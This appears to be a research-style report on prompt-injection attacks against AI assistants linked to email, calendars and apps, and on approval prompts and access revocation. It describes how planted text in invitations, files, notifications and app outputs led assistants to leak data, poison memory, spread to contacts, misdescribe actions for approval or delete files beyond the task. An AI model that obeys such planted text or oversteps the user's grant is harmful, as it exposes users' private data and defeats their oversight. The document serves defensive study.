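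So the calendar alone supplied all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, the attacker's text, and a way to send the data out, through the new event. Filters for suspicious links would not have stopped the leak because Gemini did not contact an outside website. However, the data would leak only if the calendar's sharing settings let the attacker see the new event. Otherwise, the user would just have had an unrequested entry in their calendar.

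Google already had a separate language model looking for malicious prompts, but it did not stop the attack. Miggo says this was because each instruction looked like something a user might reasonably ask for, such as a summary of their meetings or a new event. The request was harmful only because of who had made it and who would see the result, and neither was apparent from the wording. Google confirmed the finding and mitigated the flaw.

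### Planting instructions in an assistant's memory

Most injected text affects only the conversation in which the assistant reads it. But some assistants keep a memory, a set of notes about the user that they consult in later conversations. If an attacker's instructions get into that memory, they can affect those conversations even if the user never opens the malicious email or file again.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* did this to ChatGPT, and also reopened the kind of leak that ShadowLeak had used. After the earlier attacks, OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT so that it could no longer attach private data to web addresses. Less than two months after OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around the restriction. OpenAI had blocked one way of sending data out but left the lethal trifecta in place, so an attacker could still send an email and wait for the user to ask ChatGPT to do something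 with Gmail.

The memory attack required the user to share a malicious file with ChatGPT once. ChatGPT saved the attacker's instructions to memory, then carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats. In the demonstration, the task was to leak sensitive information. OpenAI had restricted the use of memory with connected apps to reduce this risk, but Radware found a gap in the restriction. The researchers also altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led it to give misleading health advice.

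ZombieAgent could also spread. ChatGPT collected email addresses from the user's inbox and passed them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same malicious message to each address. Radware warns that an attack could move through an organisation this way. That would depend on how many recipients had also connected their email to ChatGPT and then used the connection, because the message does nothing to people who only read it.

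CoSnitch also included a memory attack, separate from its malicious link. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page led Copilot to save an attacker's instruction to memory. The summary looked normal. In one demonstration by Varonis, Copilot later told the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk.

Under the definition in the previous section, the violation happens when Copilot saves the instruction, because the user's request for a summary does not cover a permanent change to Copilot's memory. The bad advice that follows may do more harm, but Copilot can give it without calling a tool, so an investigator who looked only at that later conversation might find no unauthorised action.

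The usual response to a compromised account doesn't remove an instruction planted in Copilot's memory. Varonis notes that the instruction remains after the user changes their password, ends all signed-in sessions and re-enrols their device. Those measures shut out an intruder who has got into the account, which hadn't happened here. Varonis calls the instruction permanent, but users can delete it in Copilot's memory settings if they know to look there.

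### How long the flaws stayed open

Researchers normally report a flaw privately and wait for a fix before they publish. Until then, users have no way of knowing that a connection they rely on is unsafe. The dates below come mainly from the researchers' own accounts. "Not stated" in the last column means that the account does not cover whether anyone exploited the flaw.

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Real exploitation found | Source |
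|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | No | Reddy and Gujral |
| Gemini invitation attacks | 22 February 2025 | 2025, before the researchers published | Not stated | Nassi and colleagues |
| AgentFlayer | 2025 | 2025 | Not stated | TechSpot |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | Not stated | Radware |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Not stated | Radware |
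| Gemini calendar summary | Not stated | By January 2026 | Not stated | Miggo |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | No | Varonis |

Where both dates are known, the fix took between about seven weeks (ShadowLeak) and eight months (CoSnitch). Such delays can happen without neglect, because a vendor has to reproduce the attack, change a product that many people use, and check that the change doesn't break legitimate requests. For example, within four days OpenAI had a report of ZombieAgent that had already been reproduced, but the fix took another eleven weeks.

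Varonis says the CoSnitch patches shipped on 18 August 2026, but some of the work may have come earlier, because Microsoft wrote in an advisory that day that the flaw "has already been fully mitigated". Microsoft also wrote that users need take no action, and recorded no exploitation. It credited two people besides the Varonis researcher, one of them a Microsoft employee. If they found the flaw independently, an attacker might have found it too during those eight months.

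### When connected apps share a conversation

In the cases so far, the attacker did not run any of the user's connected apps. An attacker could also offer an app and wait for people to connect it. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) studied what such an app could do to the user's other connected apps.

The catalogue of apps that run inside ChatGPT grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 by the start of May 2026, with 369 added in March. The apps share one conversation, so a user can find a flight with one app and then ask ChatGPT to add the departure to a calendar in another. Sharing a conversation also means that text from one app can influence what ChatGPT does with another.

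To test this, Wang and colleagues built a malicious app that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that searches for hotels. In one kind of attack, the user asked the malicious app about viewpoints in Tokyo and got a proper answer, but when the user later asked for hotels, ChatGPT searched in Osaka. In the other, ChatGPT called the hotel app straight away, although the user had not asked for hotels.

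Both attacks succeeded on all six models that Wang and colleagues tested: o3, two versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. One of the GPT-5.2 versions needed differently worded text. The researchers ran several conversations for each model and attack but don't report how often the attacks succeeded, so readers can't tell whether an attack worked every time or only occasionally. The tests took place by May 2026, so they don't show how later models behave.

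The hotel app had only a search tool, which limits what the second attack proves. ChatGPT's call was unauthorised because the user had not requested it, but an unwanted search is easy to ignore. The study did not test whether ChatGPT would have booked a room or sent a message in the same way. The researchers suggest that the same weakness could let an app steal data from other apps or plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, but they left both for future work.

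A real attacker would also have to get an app through OpenAI's review. The researchers never had to do this because they didn't publish their apps. Wang and colleagues think the review offers only partial protection, since an app can behave well while OpenAI examines it and change afterwards. The victim would probably not suspect the malicious app, because someone who sees hotels in the wrong city is likely to blame the hotel app or assume that ChatGPT made a mistake.

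Wang and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of isolation between apps in ChatGPT. Text from the user, the platform and every app goes into one conversation with no reliable record of who contributed what, whereas Android and iOS keep each app's data separate and control how apps communicate. The researchers want OpenAI to label text by its source, keep each app's text apart unless the user agrees to share it, and require permission before one app can affect another.

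People connect several apps so that ChatGPT can combine them, and strict separation would take much of that away. The comparison with phones is also limited, as the researchers concede. A phone's operating system can pass a message between apps without interpreting it, but ChatGPT has to read an app's results to use them, and what it reads can influence it. Isolation would therefore reduce the risk but not remove it. A record of which app supplied which text would still let ChatGPT or the user detect that an attractions app had changed a hotel search.

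The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. By their account, OpenAI ruled the report outside its reward programme for security flaws because it considers prompt injection of this kind a matter of model behaviour, not a platform vulnerability. They say the programme does have a category for attacks that extract data, which may help explain why ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent led to fixes while this report was turned away. OpenAI's ruling was about what the programme covers, not whether the attack works. The weakness was still there as of May 2026.

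### Use by criminals

Researchers did everything described above, and there is much less evidence about criminals. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. This is a reason to expect real attacks, but it does not show that criminals have used these tools to steal data.

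Sources state explicitly that no exploitation came to light in two of the cases. Microsoft's advisory on CoSnitch marks the flaw as not exploited, and Varonis also saw no sign of exploitation. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft had no evidence that EchoLeak was exploited, while Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Ravia's claim is stronger, since a company can lack evidence of an attack that took place.

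Radware's own account of the ZombieAgent vulnerability in ChatGPT describes only demonstrations and identifies no victims. But OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, says that data theft occurred before OpenAI fixed the flaw, and classifies the case as an incident with real harm. The entry appears to report a successful test as a theft, so it should not count as evidence of criminal use.

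These attacks are hard for victims to detect, so the lack of known victims does not mean there were none. ShadowLeak sent data from OpenAI's servers, where the user's employer could not see it. According to Varonis, a memory planted through CoSnitch left no log entry that ordinary security software would flag, and the outgoing request looked like any other request Copilot made to fetch a page. The companies that run the assistants are in a much better position to check, because the requests pass through their systems.

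## What a user's approval does and does not cover

An obvious remedy for attacks like ShadowLeak is to ask the user first, as Google made Gemini do more often after the invitation attacks.

An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it runs, and the host treats a click on "Allow" as consent. The click is good evidence of consent only if several things are true:

- The user saw or heard the request and knew that they were answering it.
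- The user understood it.
- The request described the real action, including any effects the user would care about.
- The action that ran was the one the user approved.

If any of these fails, an action may be unauthorised even though the log shows an approval. The click must also come from the user, but some agents can press the button themselves.

### An ordinary reply taken as consent

Or Yair, who had worked on the invitation attacks with Nassi, later found a way past Google's new defences. SafeBreach, the security company where he works, described it in *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026). Gemini's voice assistant on Android could treat the phone's notifications as context, so an attacker could plant text there by sending a message through WhatsApp, Slack or SMS. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker could then open the victim's internet-connected windows, make the phone join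 a Zoom call or alter Gemini's long-term memory, without a malicious app on the phone.

A confirmation step did not prevent this, even though the victim never agreed to open a window. According to Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026), the researchers made what the user heard differ from what Gemini's security check received. The user could give an ordinary reply to something harmless, and Gemini's safeguards could treat it as consent to a hidden action.

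According to OffSeq's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, SafeBreach reported the flaw in August 2025 and Google patched it that November by improving Gemini's content classifier. A classifier can stop messages that it recognises as hostile, but it doesn't ensure that the user heard the question. An assistant could address that by showing the pending action on the screen and accepting only a tap there, but this would sacrifice the hands-free use that people want from a voice assistant.

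### How often people notice a dangerous request

Programmers who use Claude Code can see dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It concluded that people stop paying close attention after approving enough of them, which it calls approval fatigue. Anthropic built auto mode partly to reduce the number of prompts users have to click through. In August 2026, it put the acceptance rate at 97%.

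Most commands in a coding session are harmless, so a user who read every one would still approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed.

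Fatigue explains only part of this. Testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, when they were fairly fresh, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone who sees two prompts a day from a mail connector may therefore not do much better, although a request to send an email is easier to understand than a line of code.

The exact figure may be unreliable, because the testers had none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful, and because Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default. Still, manual review would match auto mode on these commands only if the true figure were more than six times the reported one.

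Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern the approach rather than safety. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a prompt about one command in a long series, because the prompt leaves the user to work out why the agent is asking to run it.

If a user approves an accurate prompt without reading it, it is hard to say whether the resulting action is a violation. The host followed the user's recorded answer, so an investigator would probably have to count the action as permitted, even though the prompt did not protect the user.

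### When the agent describes its own action

Careful reading doesn't help if the text is false. In many coding agents, the agent itself writes the summary that the user approves, and it may be following planted instructions at the time. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, notes that vendors who received a report of this weakness treated it as outside the threats they plan for. Weng calls the missing property consent integrity and gives it four conditions:

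1. A trusted program outside the agent builds the description from the real action.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and whether the action destroys anything.
3. The agent cannot alter the prompt or answer it.
4. No other action can run under the same approval.

The idea comes from digital signatures and hardware wallets, devices that display a cryptocurrency payment on their own screen so that a compromised computer cannot misrepresent it. An agent's actions are harder to display than a payment, which has an amount and a recipient. The agent may try to run an obscure command, and the trusted program has to work out what the command would do.

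Weng built a prototype that lets tools on a trusted list run without prompting the user unless it detects something dangerous in the command. It silently let through 10% of 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary programs, all through trusted tools. It also marked 87% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, mostly because the tool was not on the list. With so many warnings, users would soon go back to clicking without reading. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but more missed attacks.

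The prototype covers only part of the design. Weng assumes the agent cannot bypass the trusted program or tamper with the prompt, and leaves open whether people would understand a truthful description.

The trade-off should be milder for connected apps. A call to send an email has the recipient, subject and attachment in separate fields, so a host can display them with little decoding. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's account of the call, and 98% when they saw a description drawn from the real call. People may gain much less from such descriptions, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that was in plain view.

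### When an approved call does more than the user expects

An accurate description of a call can omit its side effects. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that installs the packages a software project needs. The user approved exactly that command, but the installation also started a script and wrote a file in the project. The approval record listed the command correctly but omitted the file.

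One study compared 111 approval records with what then ran, looking at six broad kinds of effect, such as changing a file or contacting the network. In 40 records, the explicit fields left out at least one kind of effect. Taking into account general knowledge of what such commands do, the number of incomplete records fell to 17, and adding details available before the decision, such as configuration files, brought it down to 13. A better approval prompt could therefore have covered the missing effects in about two-thirds of the 40 records.

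Failing to mention one of a command's effects isn't necessarily a violation. The command would have the same effects if a person ran it, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues count an authorisation failure only if the unmentioned effect should have changed the decision. A user who approves an installation, for example, probably expects it to write files. The omission becomes dangerous when an attacker has tampered with something the installation runs.

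They propose predicting the effects and adding them to the record before anyone approves it. Across 17 workflows, this cut the number of missing effects from 10 to 3. But the policy they tested required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, including nine in which the workflow had no kind of effect beyond those the command already implied. A stricter test for when to require another approval would have reduced this to 7 cases, but would have missed two of the seven in which the command left something out.

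The effect of a call can also change after the user approves it. Suppose a user approves an email to a team's shared address, and someone adds an outside contractor to the team before the assistant sends it. The call is identical, but the email now reaches an outsider. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this stale consent. The paper proposes a program called EffectGuard, which does a trial run of an action and asks the user to approve its effects. Just before the action runs, EffectGuard checks that the effects are still within what the user approved.

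The tests used 1,377 actions that language models had proposed in four simulated settings. Approvals tied to the tool, the session or the call's arguments let through unsafe effects broader than the user had approved in 7.8% of cases. EffectGuard let through none and blocked no harmless cases. The 7.8% rate can't be applied to Gmail or Slack, because it depends on how a service identifies items. Services that accept a reference whose meaning can change, such as "the latest version", create more opportunities for stale consent than services that require an exact item. EffectGuard also requires the host to know in advance what a call would do, which isn't always possible with someone else's service.

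Several harmless approvals can also add up to something the user has forbidden. For example, a user tells the assistant not to share client names outside the company. The assistant copies notes from a client file into a summary, and an hour later asks for permission to email the summary to a supplier. The prompt may describe the email accurately, but a user who has forgotten the earlier step has no reason to refuse.

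*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that the prompt repeat the user's restriction word for word, name the actual file and recipient, and state the combined effect of the earlier steps and the new one. The user should also be able to check each claim. This prompt takes longer to read, so a host would have to reserve it for the few requests that need it.

### "Allow once", "always allow" and bounded permission

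How long an approval lasts matters as much as what it describes. Suppose a user asks the assistant to email the quarterly report to an accountant, and the host asks for approval. Three months later, the assistant tries to send two more emails. One contains the next report, which the user wants the accountant to have. The other would send the payroll file to a stranger, because the assistant is following instructions planted in text.

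| What the user chose the first time | Next report to the accountant | Payroll file to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow once" | The host asks again | The host asks again |
| "Always allow" | The email goes without a prompt | The email goes without a prompt |
| Bounded permission (files from the reports folder, to the accountant only) | The email goes without a prompt | The host asks again |

"Allow once" is the safest choice for someone who reads every prompt, but few people seem to do so. In a study of 16 people by Li and colleagues, only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of them. A standing approval can also apply more widely than the user expects. *Approval Laundering* (2026), which is not the paper by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, lists cases in which an agent uses an approval in a later session, or a helper agent inherits it without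 asking again.

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that runs on the host's side of MCP, to make bounded permission practical. It describes each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call would do. If the user has already allowed calls of that kind, ConLeash lets the call run. Otherwise it prompts the user with a few possible limits, such as one file, one folder or everything in a project.

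ConLeash was tested on replays of 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. The sessions contained 291 calls that went beyond what the user had allowed earlier, and ConLeash caught 278 of them. "Always allow" caught none, as expected from its design. More surprisingly, Claude Code's auto mode caught only 6. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode approved this as an ordinary file operation.

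This is compatible with Anthropic's experiment, in which auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands, because auto mode mainly judged whether an action was dangerous in itself, while ConLeash checked whether the user had allowed it. This difference matters for connected apps, where an attacker's request often looks like an ordinary email or calendar change. The comparison is biased towards ConLeash, because Li and colleagues identified the 291 calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, and Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode.

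In the user study, each of the 16 participants did three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary prompt offering "allow", "deny" and "always allow". They chose a bounded "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited version in 13.3% of their decisions with the ordinary prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

That result is promising, but the study was very small. Li and colleagues recruited participants through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and a few short tasks can't show how people would behave after months of use. Users may also choose the wrong limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

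Participants could also write rules in their own words, and ConLeash enforced 45 of 48. The other three, such as a request not to touch someone's photos, were too vague for it to interpret. It also could not enforce some clear rules. For example, it could not enforce a ban on adding outsiders to calendar events, because it could not tell an outside email address from an internal one. A limit on files and recipients also does not check content, so if planted text led the assistant to put false figures in the quarterly report, the report would still go to the accountant.

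### What ChatGPT and Claude ask about

ChatGPT uses the "Allow low-risk actions" setting unless the user or their organisation has chosen another, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Under this setting, ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically and may ask about riskier ones or refuse them. OpenAI says actions that may need more review include sending an email, deleting a file, changing who can see something and making a purchase.

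Users can choose stricter settings. "Allow read actions" makes ChatGPT ask before any change, and "Always ask" makes it ask before reading as well. With "Allow read actions", ChatGPT can still read planted text in a mailbox without asking, so the user can first intervene when it tries to change something.

When ChatGPT does ask for approval, the user may be able to refuse, allow the action once, allow future low-risk actions on that account, or choose "Always allow". OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" as a lasting permission to members of managed workspaces, or for actions that need an additional safety review. None of these choices limits the approval to one recipient or folder. *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, requests similar limits. The user approved the same kind of update to the note-taking app Notion every time, and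 wanted to allow it for selected pages or for the next 30 minutes.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people who connect an app to Claude will therefore be asked for approval only when the automated check blocks an action and Claude can't find another way to do the task. They can still have Claude ask before every use of a particular connector tool. On Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic, an owner can also set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for the whole organisation, and members cannot override a restriction.

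Claude's browser extension offers the same choice between approving each action and relying on the automated check. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, it also has a Skip mode, in which Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. In every mode, Claude still needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website.

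A single click can also approve a whole task. According to Anthropic, when someone in a shared channel asks Claude to use their own connectors, Claude shows them a private prompt. Clicking "Allow" starts the work in auto mode, where Claude uses the connectors as the task requires and an automated check, rather than the user, decides whether to allow most of the individual calls.

### The case for keeping prompts

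Like the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's evidence from real use favours the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This was not a controlled comparison, since users could choose their mode and a model graded the harm.

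Asking the user is still worthwhile, because they often know things that an automated check can't find out, such as whether they owe a supplier money. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's forged-approval case, asking the user might settle the matter.

Approval prompts also help when a connected app changes. On Anthropic's developer platform, agents need approval by default to use tools from MCP servers, so that a tool added later doesn't run without it. Anthropic's own agent tools run without approval by default.

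Automated checks also rely on human review. Claude Code returns to manual approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and that users of the browser extension supervise tasks that involve money, important files or messages sent in their name.

Without permission prompts, users may also lose control over what the assistant can do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems that also discusses commercial agents, finds that companies tend to offer AI-based checks as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users cannot always control those checks. Someone who turns off annoying prompts may have to rely on a model's judgement of what is safe, with no way to tell it that the payroll file must never leave the company.

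Approval prompts seem most useful when they are rare and concern something the user can judge, such as a payment or a new recipient. Requiring approval for every calendar lookup as well wastes the attention that those decisions need. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that highly sensitive decisions could require the user to authenticate, not just click yes or no, but treats the threshold for prompting the user as an open question. Authentication outside the agent's reach would make it harder for the agent to answer for the user and might make the user pause, but it wouldn't help someone who had misunderstood the request.

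## What happens when a user turns off or disconnects an app

Approval prompts only govern access that an assistant already has. A user who finds a strange message in their sent mail will probably want to take that access away. They can do this in several ways, which affect different parts of the connection:

- **Disabling** an app hides it from the assistant. The host leaves the app's tools off the list it gives the model, but the grant remains.
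- **Disconnecting** an app removes the link on the assistant's side, so the assistant stops using the account.
- **Revoking** the grant cancels it at the service that issued it, such as Google, which then rejects the assistant's token.

Many people also change their password after a security scare, which may or may not end the assistant's access. The table shows what each step does for someone who has connected ChatGPT to a Google account. "Not documented" means OpenAI's help pages on connected apps don't cover it.

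| Step | Grant and token | Task already running | Scheduled tasks | Copied data | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the app in one chat | Probably unchanged | Not documented | Probably continue | Probably stays | Probably stays |
| Disable it in workspace settings | Administrators manage Google's permissions separately | Not documented | Can no longer use the app | Chats not documented; an administrator's index may be deleted | Not documented |
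| Disconnect it | ChatGPT stops using the account; cancellation at Google not documented | Not documented | Lose the account; the user pauses or deletes them separately | Chats and saved files stay | Stays |
| Revoke the grant at Google | Refresh token stops working; an access token may last until it expires | New calls fail once Google rejects the token | Lose the account | Stays | Stays |
| Change the Google password | Cancelled if the token covers Gmail, otherwise unchanged | Depends on the token | Depends on the token | Stays | Stays |

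### Disabling and disconnecting

OpenAI's main page on connected apps doesn't cover switching an app off in a single chat, so the entries for that step are inferred from how hosts work. If the host only removes the app's tools from one conversation, it has no reason to notify Google, and the token should still work everywhere else.

An app stays connected when a user turns off suggested prompts or memory, or chooses a stricter approval setting, according to OpenAI. Users could mistake these changes for withdrawing the app's access.

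In a company workspace, an administrator can disable an app for everyone. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns that this may permanently delete content ChatGPT has indexed in advance. Administrators can also disable individual actions, such as sending mail, but OpenAI tells them to manage existing Google permissions in Google's settings. A company that disables an action in ChatGPT may therefore leave the matching permission in place at Google.

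Disconnecting an app goes further than turning it off, because it stops future access through that account. However, OpenAI notes that other connected accounts and connections run by an administrator can stay active. An employee who disconnects their own Google Drive may therefore still be able to find company files in ChatGPT through the workspace's connection.

OpenAI doesn't say whether disconnecting also cancels the token at Google. If OpenAI only deletes its own copy, ChatGPT can no longer use the account, but anyone who had stolen a copy of the token still could. A user can make sure the token is cancelled by also removing ChatGPT from the list of connected apps in their Google account.

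OpenAI also doesn't say what happens to a task that is already running when a user disconnects an app. This matters most for modes such as Deep Research, which may run for half an hour. Someone who disconnects Gmail after ten minutes doesn't know whether ChatGPT will stop at once, fail at its next request to Gmail, or finish the report from the emails it has already read.

### Revoking the grant

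An assistant can ask the issuing service to cancel a token. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, the standard also known as RFC 7009, set out how:

1. The app sends the token to a special address at the service, along with proof of its own identity where it has any.
2. The service checks that it issued the token to that app.
3. The service invalidates the token immediately, and may cancel related tokens and the grant behind them.
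4. The service confirms, and the app must not try to use the token again.

The standard is meant for cases such as a user uninstalling an app, where a valid grant could otherwise remain after the user has forgotten about it. It gives apps a way to send this request but doesn't oblige them to do so when a user disconnects. Users can also revoke a grant themselves at the service, and apps have to be ready for a token to stop working at any time.

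Cancellation does not always take effect immediately. A large service runs on many servers, and the cancellation may reach some later than others. The effect also depends on the type of token, because the standard requires services to support cancelling long-lived refresh tokens but only recommends it for short-lived access tokens.

Revoking an assistant's access may not take effect immediately, because services check access tokens in different ways. Some look up each token in a central record, so a cancellation takes effect at the next request. Others issue self-contained tokens, which include all the information needed to check them, so the server that holds the user's data may never consult the record. If the assistant received a one-hour token of this kind at 9:40 and the user revokes the grant at 10:00, the assistant may be able to read mail until 10:40, but it can't get a new token.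 Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short token lifetimes as one way to limit this delay.

The OAuth standard doesn't apply to some connections. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's plugins for iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar use an app-specific password from Apple instead.

### Changing the password

Since OAuth replaced stored passwords, a new password often leaves connected apps working.

Notebookcheck's *Your new Google password does not lock out the old apps* (2026) lists the reasons a token can stop working, according to Google's developer documentation. Changing the password stops a token only if the token covers Gmail, so an app with access only to the user's calendar, contacts, photos or Drive files keeps its access. A token also stops working if the user revokes the grant, nobody uses the token for six months, the account has too many live tokens, a time-limited grant expires, or an administrator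 restricts a service.

Winser and Chun (2016), in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, announced the Gmail exception for organisations' accounts from October 2016. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* confirms that a password change invalidates access tokens as well as refresh tokens. A mail program already connected through the older IMAP system can keep working until its access token expires, usually within an hour.

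ChatGPT lets people authorise several Google apps in one step, but OpenAI doesn't say whether those apps share a token. This may affect what happens when a user changes their Google password. If Gmail and Calendar share a token, the change should disconnect both, but if they have separate tokens, Calendar will stay connected.

Changing the password is still sensible if someone may have stolen it. But the change won't stop the next planted email from working unless it also cancels the assistant's token.

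Notebookcheck reports that Google's Gemini lists its connected apps separately from the apps that can access the user's Google account. A user who removes apps from one list may not realise that the other exists.

### What the assistant keeps

Disconnecting an app doesn't delete the data the assistant has already read from it. ChatGPT keeps existing chats, saved files and memories, and the user has to delete each separately. If they delete a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons and for data it has already separated from the user's identity. Google likewise warns that an app may keep data it received before the user removed its access.

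Disconnecting Gmail also wouldn't remove an instruction that a malicious email had planted in ChatGPT's memory, just as changing a password didn't remove the memories planted through CoSnitch.

People may also forget about scheduled tasks, which ChatGPT can run at set times or when an event occurs, such as a new email arriving. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from monitoring the mailbox, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this deletes the task, or whether the task would resume if the user reconnected Gmail. If the user has shared the task, anyone who copied it runs their copy through their own accounts, and deleting the shared link doesn't delete those copies.

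*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It finds that researchers have concentrated more on how agents accumulate and retrieve this information than on how to control, repair or give it up. The survey counts permissions and stored credentials as part of this information, and warns that a stored credential may still grant access long after the user meant that access to end.

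Someone who suspects an attack should delete any scheduled tasks that use the app, disconnect the app, and remove the assistant's access at the service that granted it. They should then check the assistant's memory for anything they don't recognise.

### Work the assistant has handed on

Even if Google fully revokes an assistant's access, a task may still run if the assistant has already handed it to another service. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a newsletter to customers the next morning. The assistant copies the addresses from the user's contacts and gives the job to a mailing service, which queues it. If the user disconnects everything that evening, the newsletter may still go out, because the mailing service no longer needs the assistant or the token for the contacts.

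Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why the usual signs that an agent has stopped can be misleading. A reply confirming a cancellation may mean only that a service accepted the request or tried to cancel. MCP, for example, treats task cancellation as cooperative, so the underlying work may continue. Jobs that a program sent elsewhere don't necessarily stop when the program exits. Cancelling one token may not affect other tokens derived from it, or work that a service has already accepted.

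Stopping everything connected with the task isn't a good answer either. Zhu and Wang describe a worker program that serves two users, A and B. If A withdraws permission, shutting down the worker would also stop B's legitimate work, but leaving it running could let it finish A's job using B's permission.

The proposed solution first records when A's permission ends and stops issuing new authority under it. Every service that could still act for A then blocks further actions under the old permission and reports what it accepted before the block. The system also accounts for messages in transit, since two services can each report an empty queue while a job is travelling between them. It declares that A's permission can cause no further actions only when all the reports agree. If a service doesn't report, the system records the result as indeterminate instead of assuming success.

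In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action scheduled before the shutdown still took effect in both runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in one run that ended the permission without putting up barriers. In the runs with barriers, the action was rejected. The tests didn't involve outside services, where the method would face its main difficulty. A service that offers no way to check, block or time out a pending job can't provide the evidence the method needs, and the user can't force it to.

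Access is harder to revoke when agents delegate to other agents. An assistant might ask a specialist agent to search for flights, and that agent might pass part of the job to another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved".

How hard it is to cancel access that agents have passed on depends on how they delegate it. In one design, an agent asks a central server for a token with narrower permissions each time it delegates. This adds a delay, but the server has a record of every token and can cancel them more easily. In another, an agent can make the narrower token without contacting a server. This is faster and works between organisations that share no central server, but nobody may have a full list of the tokens to cancel. If the user then revokes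 the first agent's access, there is no clear way to notify the other agents immediately.

South describes some partial remedies. Services can notify one another when a user withdraws access, using a standard called the Shared Signals Framework. A token can also cap the number of actions an agent may take, which limits the damage if revocation is slow. For example, an agent permitted to send five emails can't send five hundred before the revocation takes effect. A cap suits short tasks better than long ones, where nobody knows in advance how many actions the agent will need.

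Long tasks also need permissions that last. South gives the example of an agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. It can't depend on a token that expires when the user logs out, so it needs an identity of its own. But then an attacker who takes over the agent could misuse it for weeks, and to stop this the company would have to remove the agent's identity from every system that recognises it, not just cancel one token.

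### When a revocation arrives but has no effect

Notifying every service of a revocation only helps if the message changes what the service does. Large organisations often put gateways between agents and their tools to check whether an agent has permission. Each gateway may keep its own copy of that permission to avoid querying a central server every time, so every copy has to be updated after a revocation.

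In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) divide this process into six stages:

- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** It puts a message about the revocation in a queue.
- **C2:** The receiving system acknowledges the message.
- **C3:** The receiving system checks and stores the message.
- **C4:** Every gateway updates its copy and confirms that it will refuse the agent.
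- **C5:** During a set period afterwards, no forbidden action takes effect.

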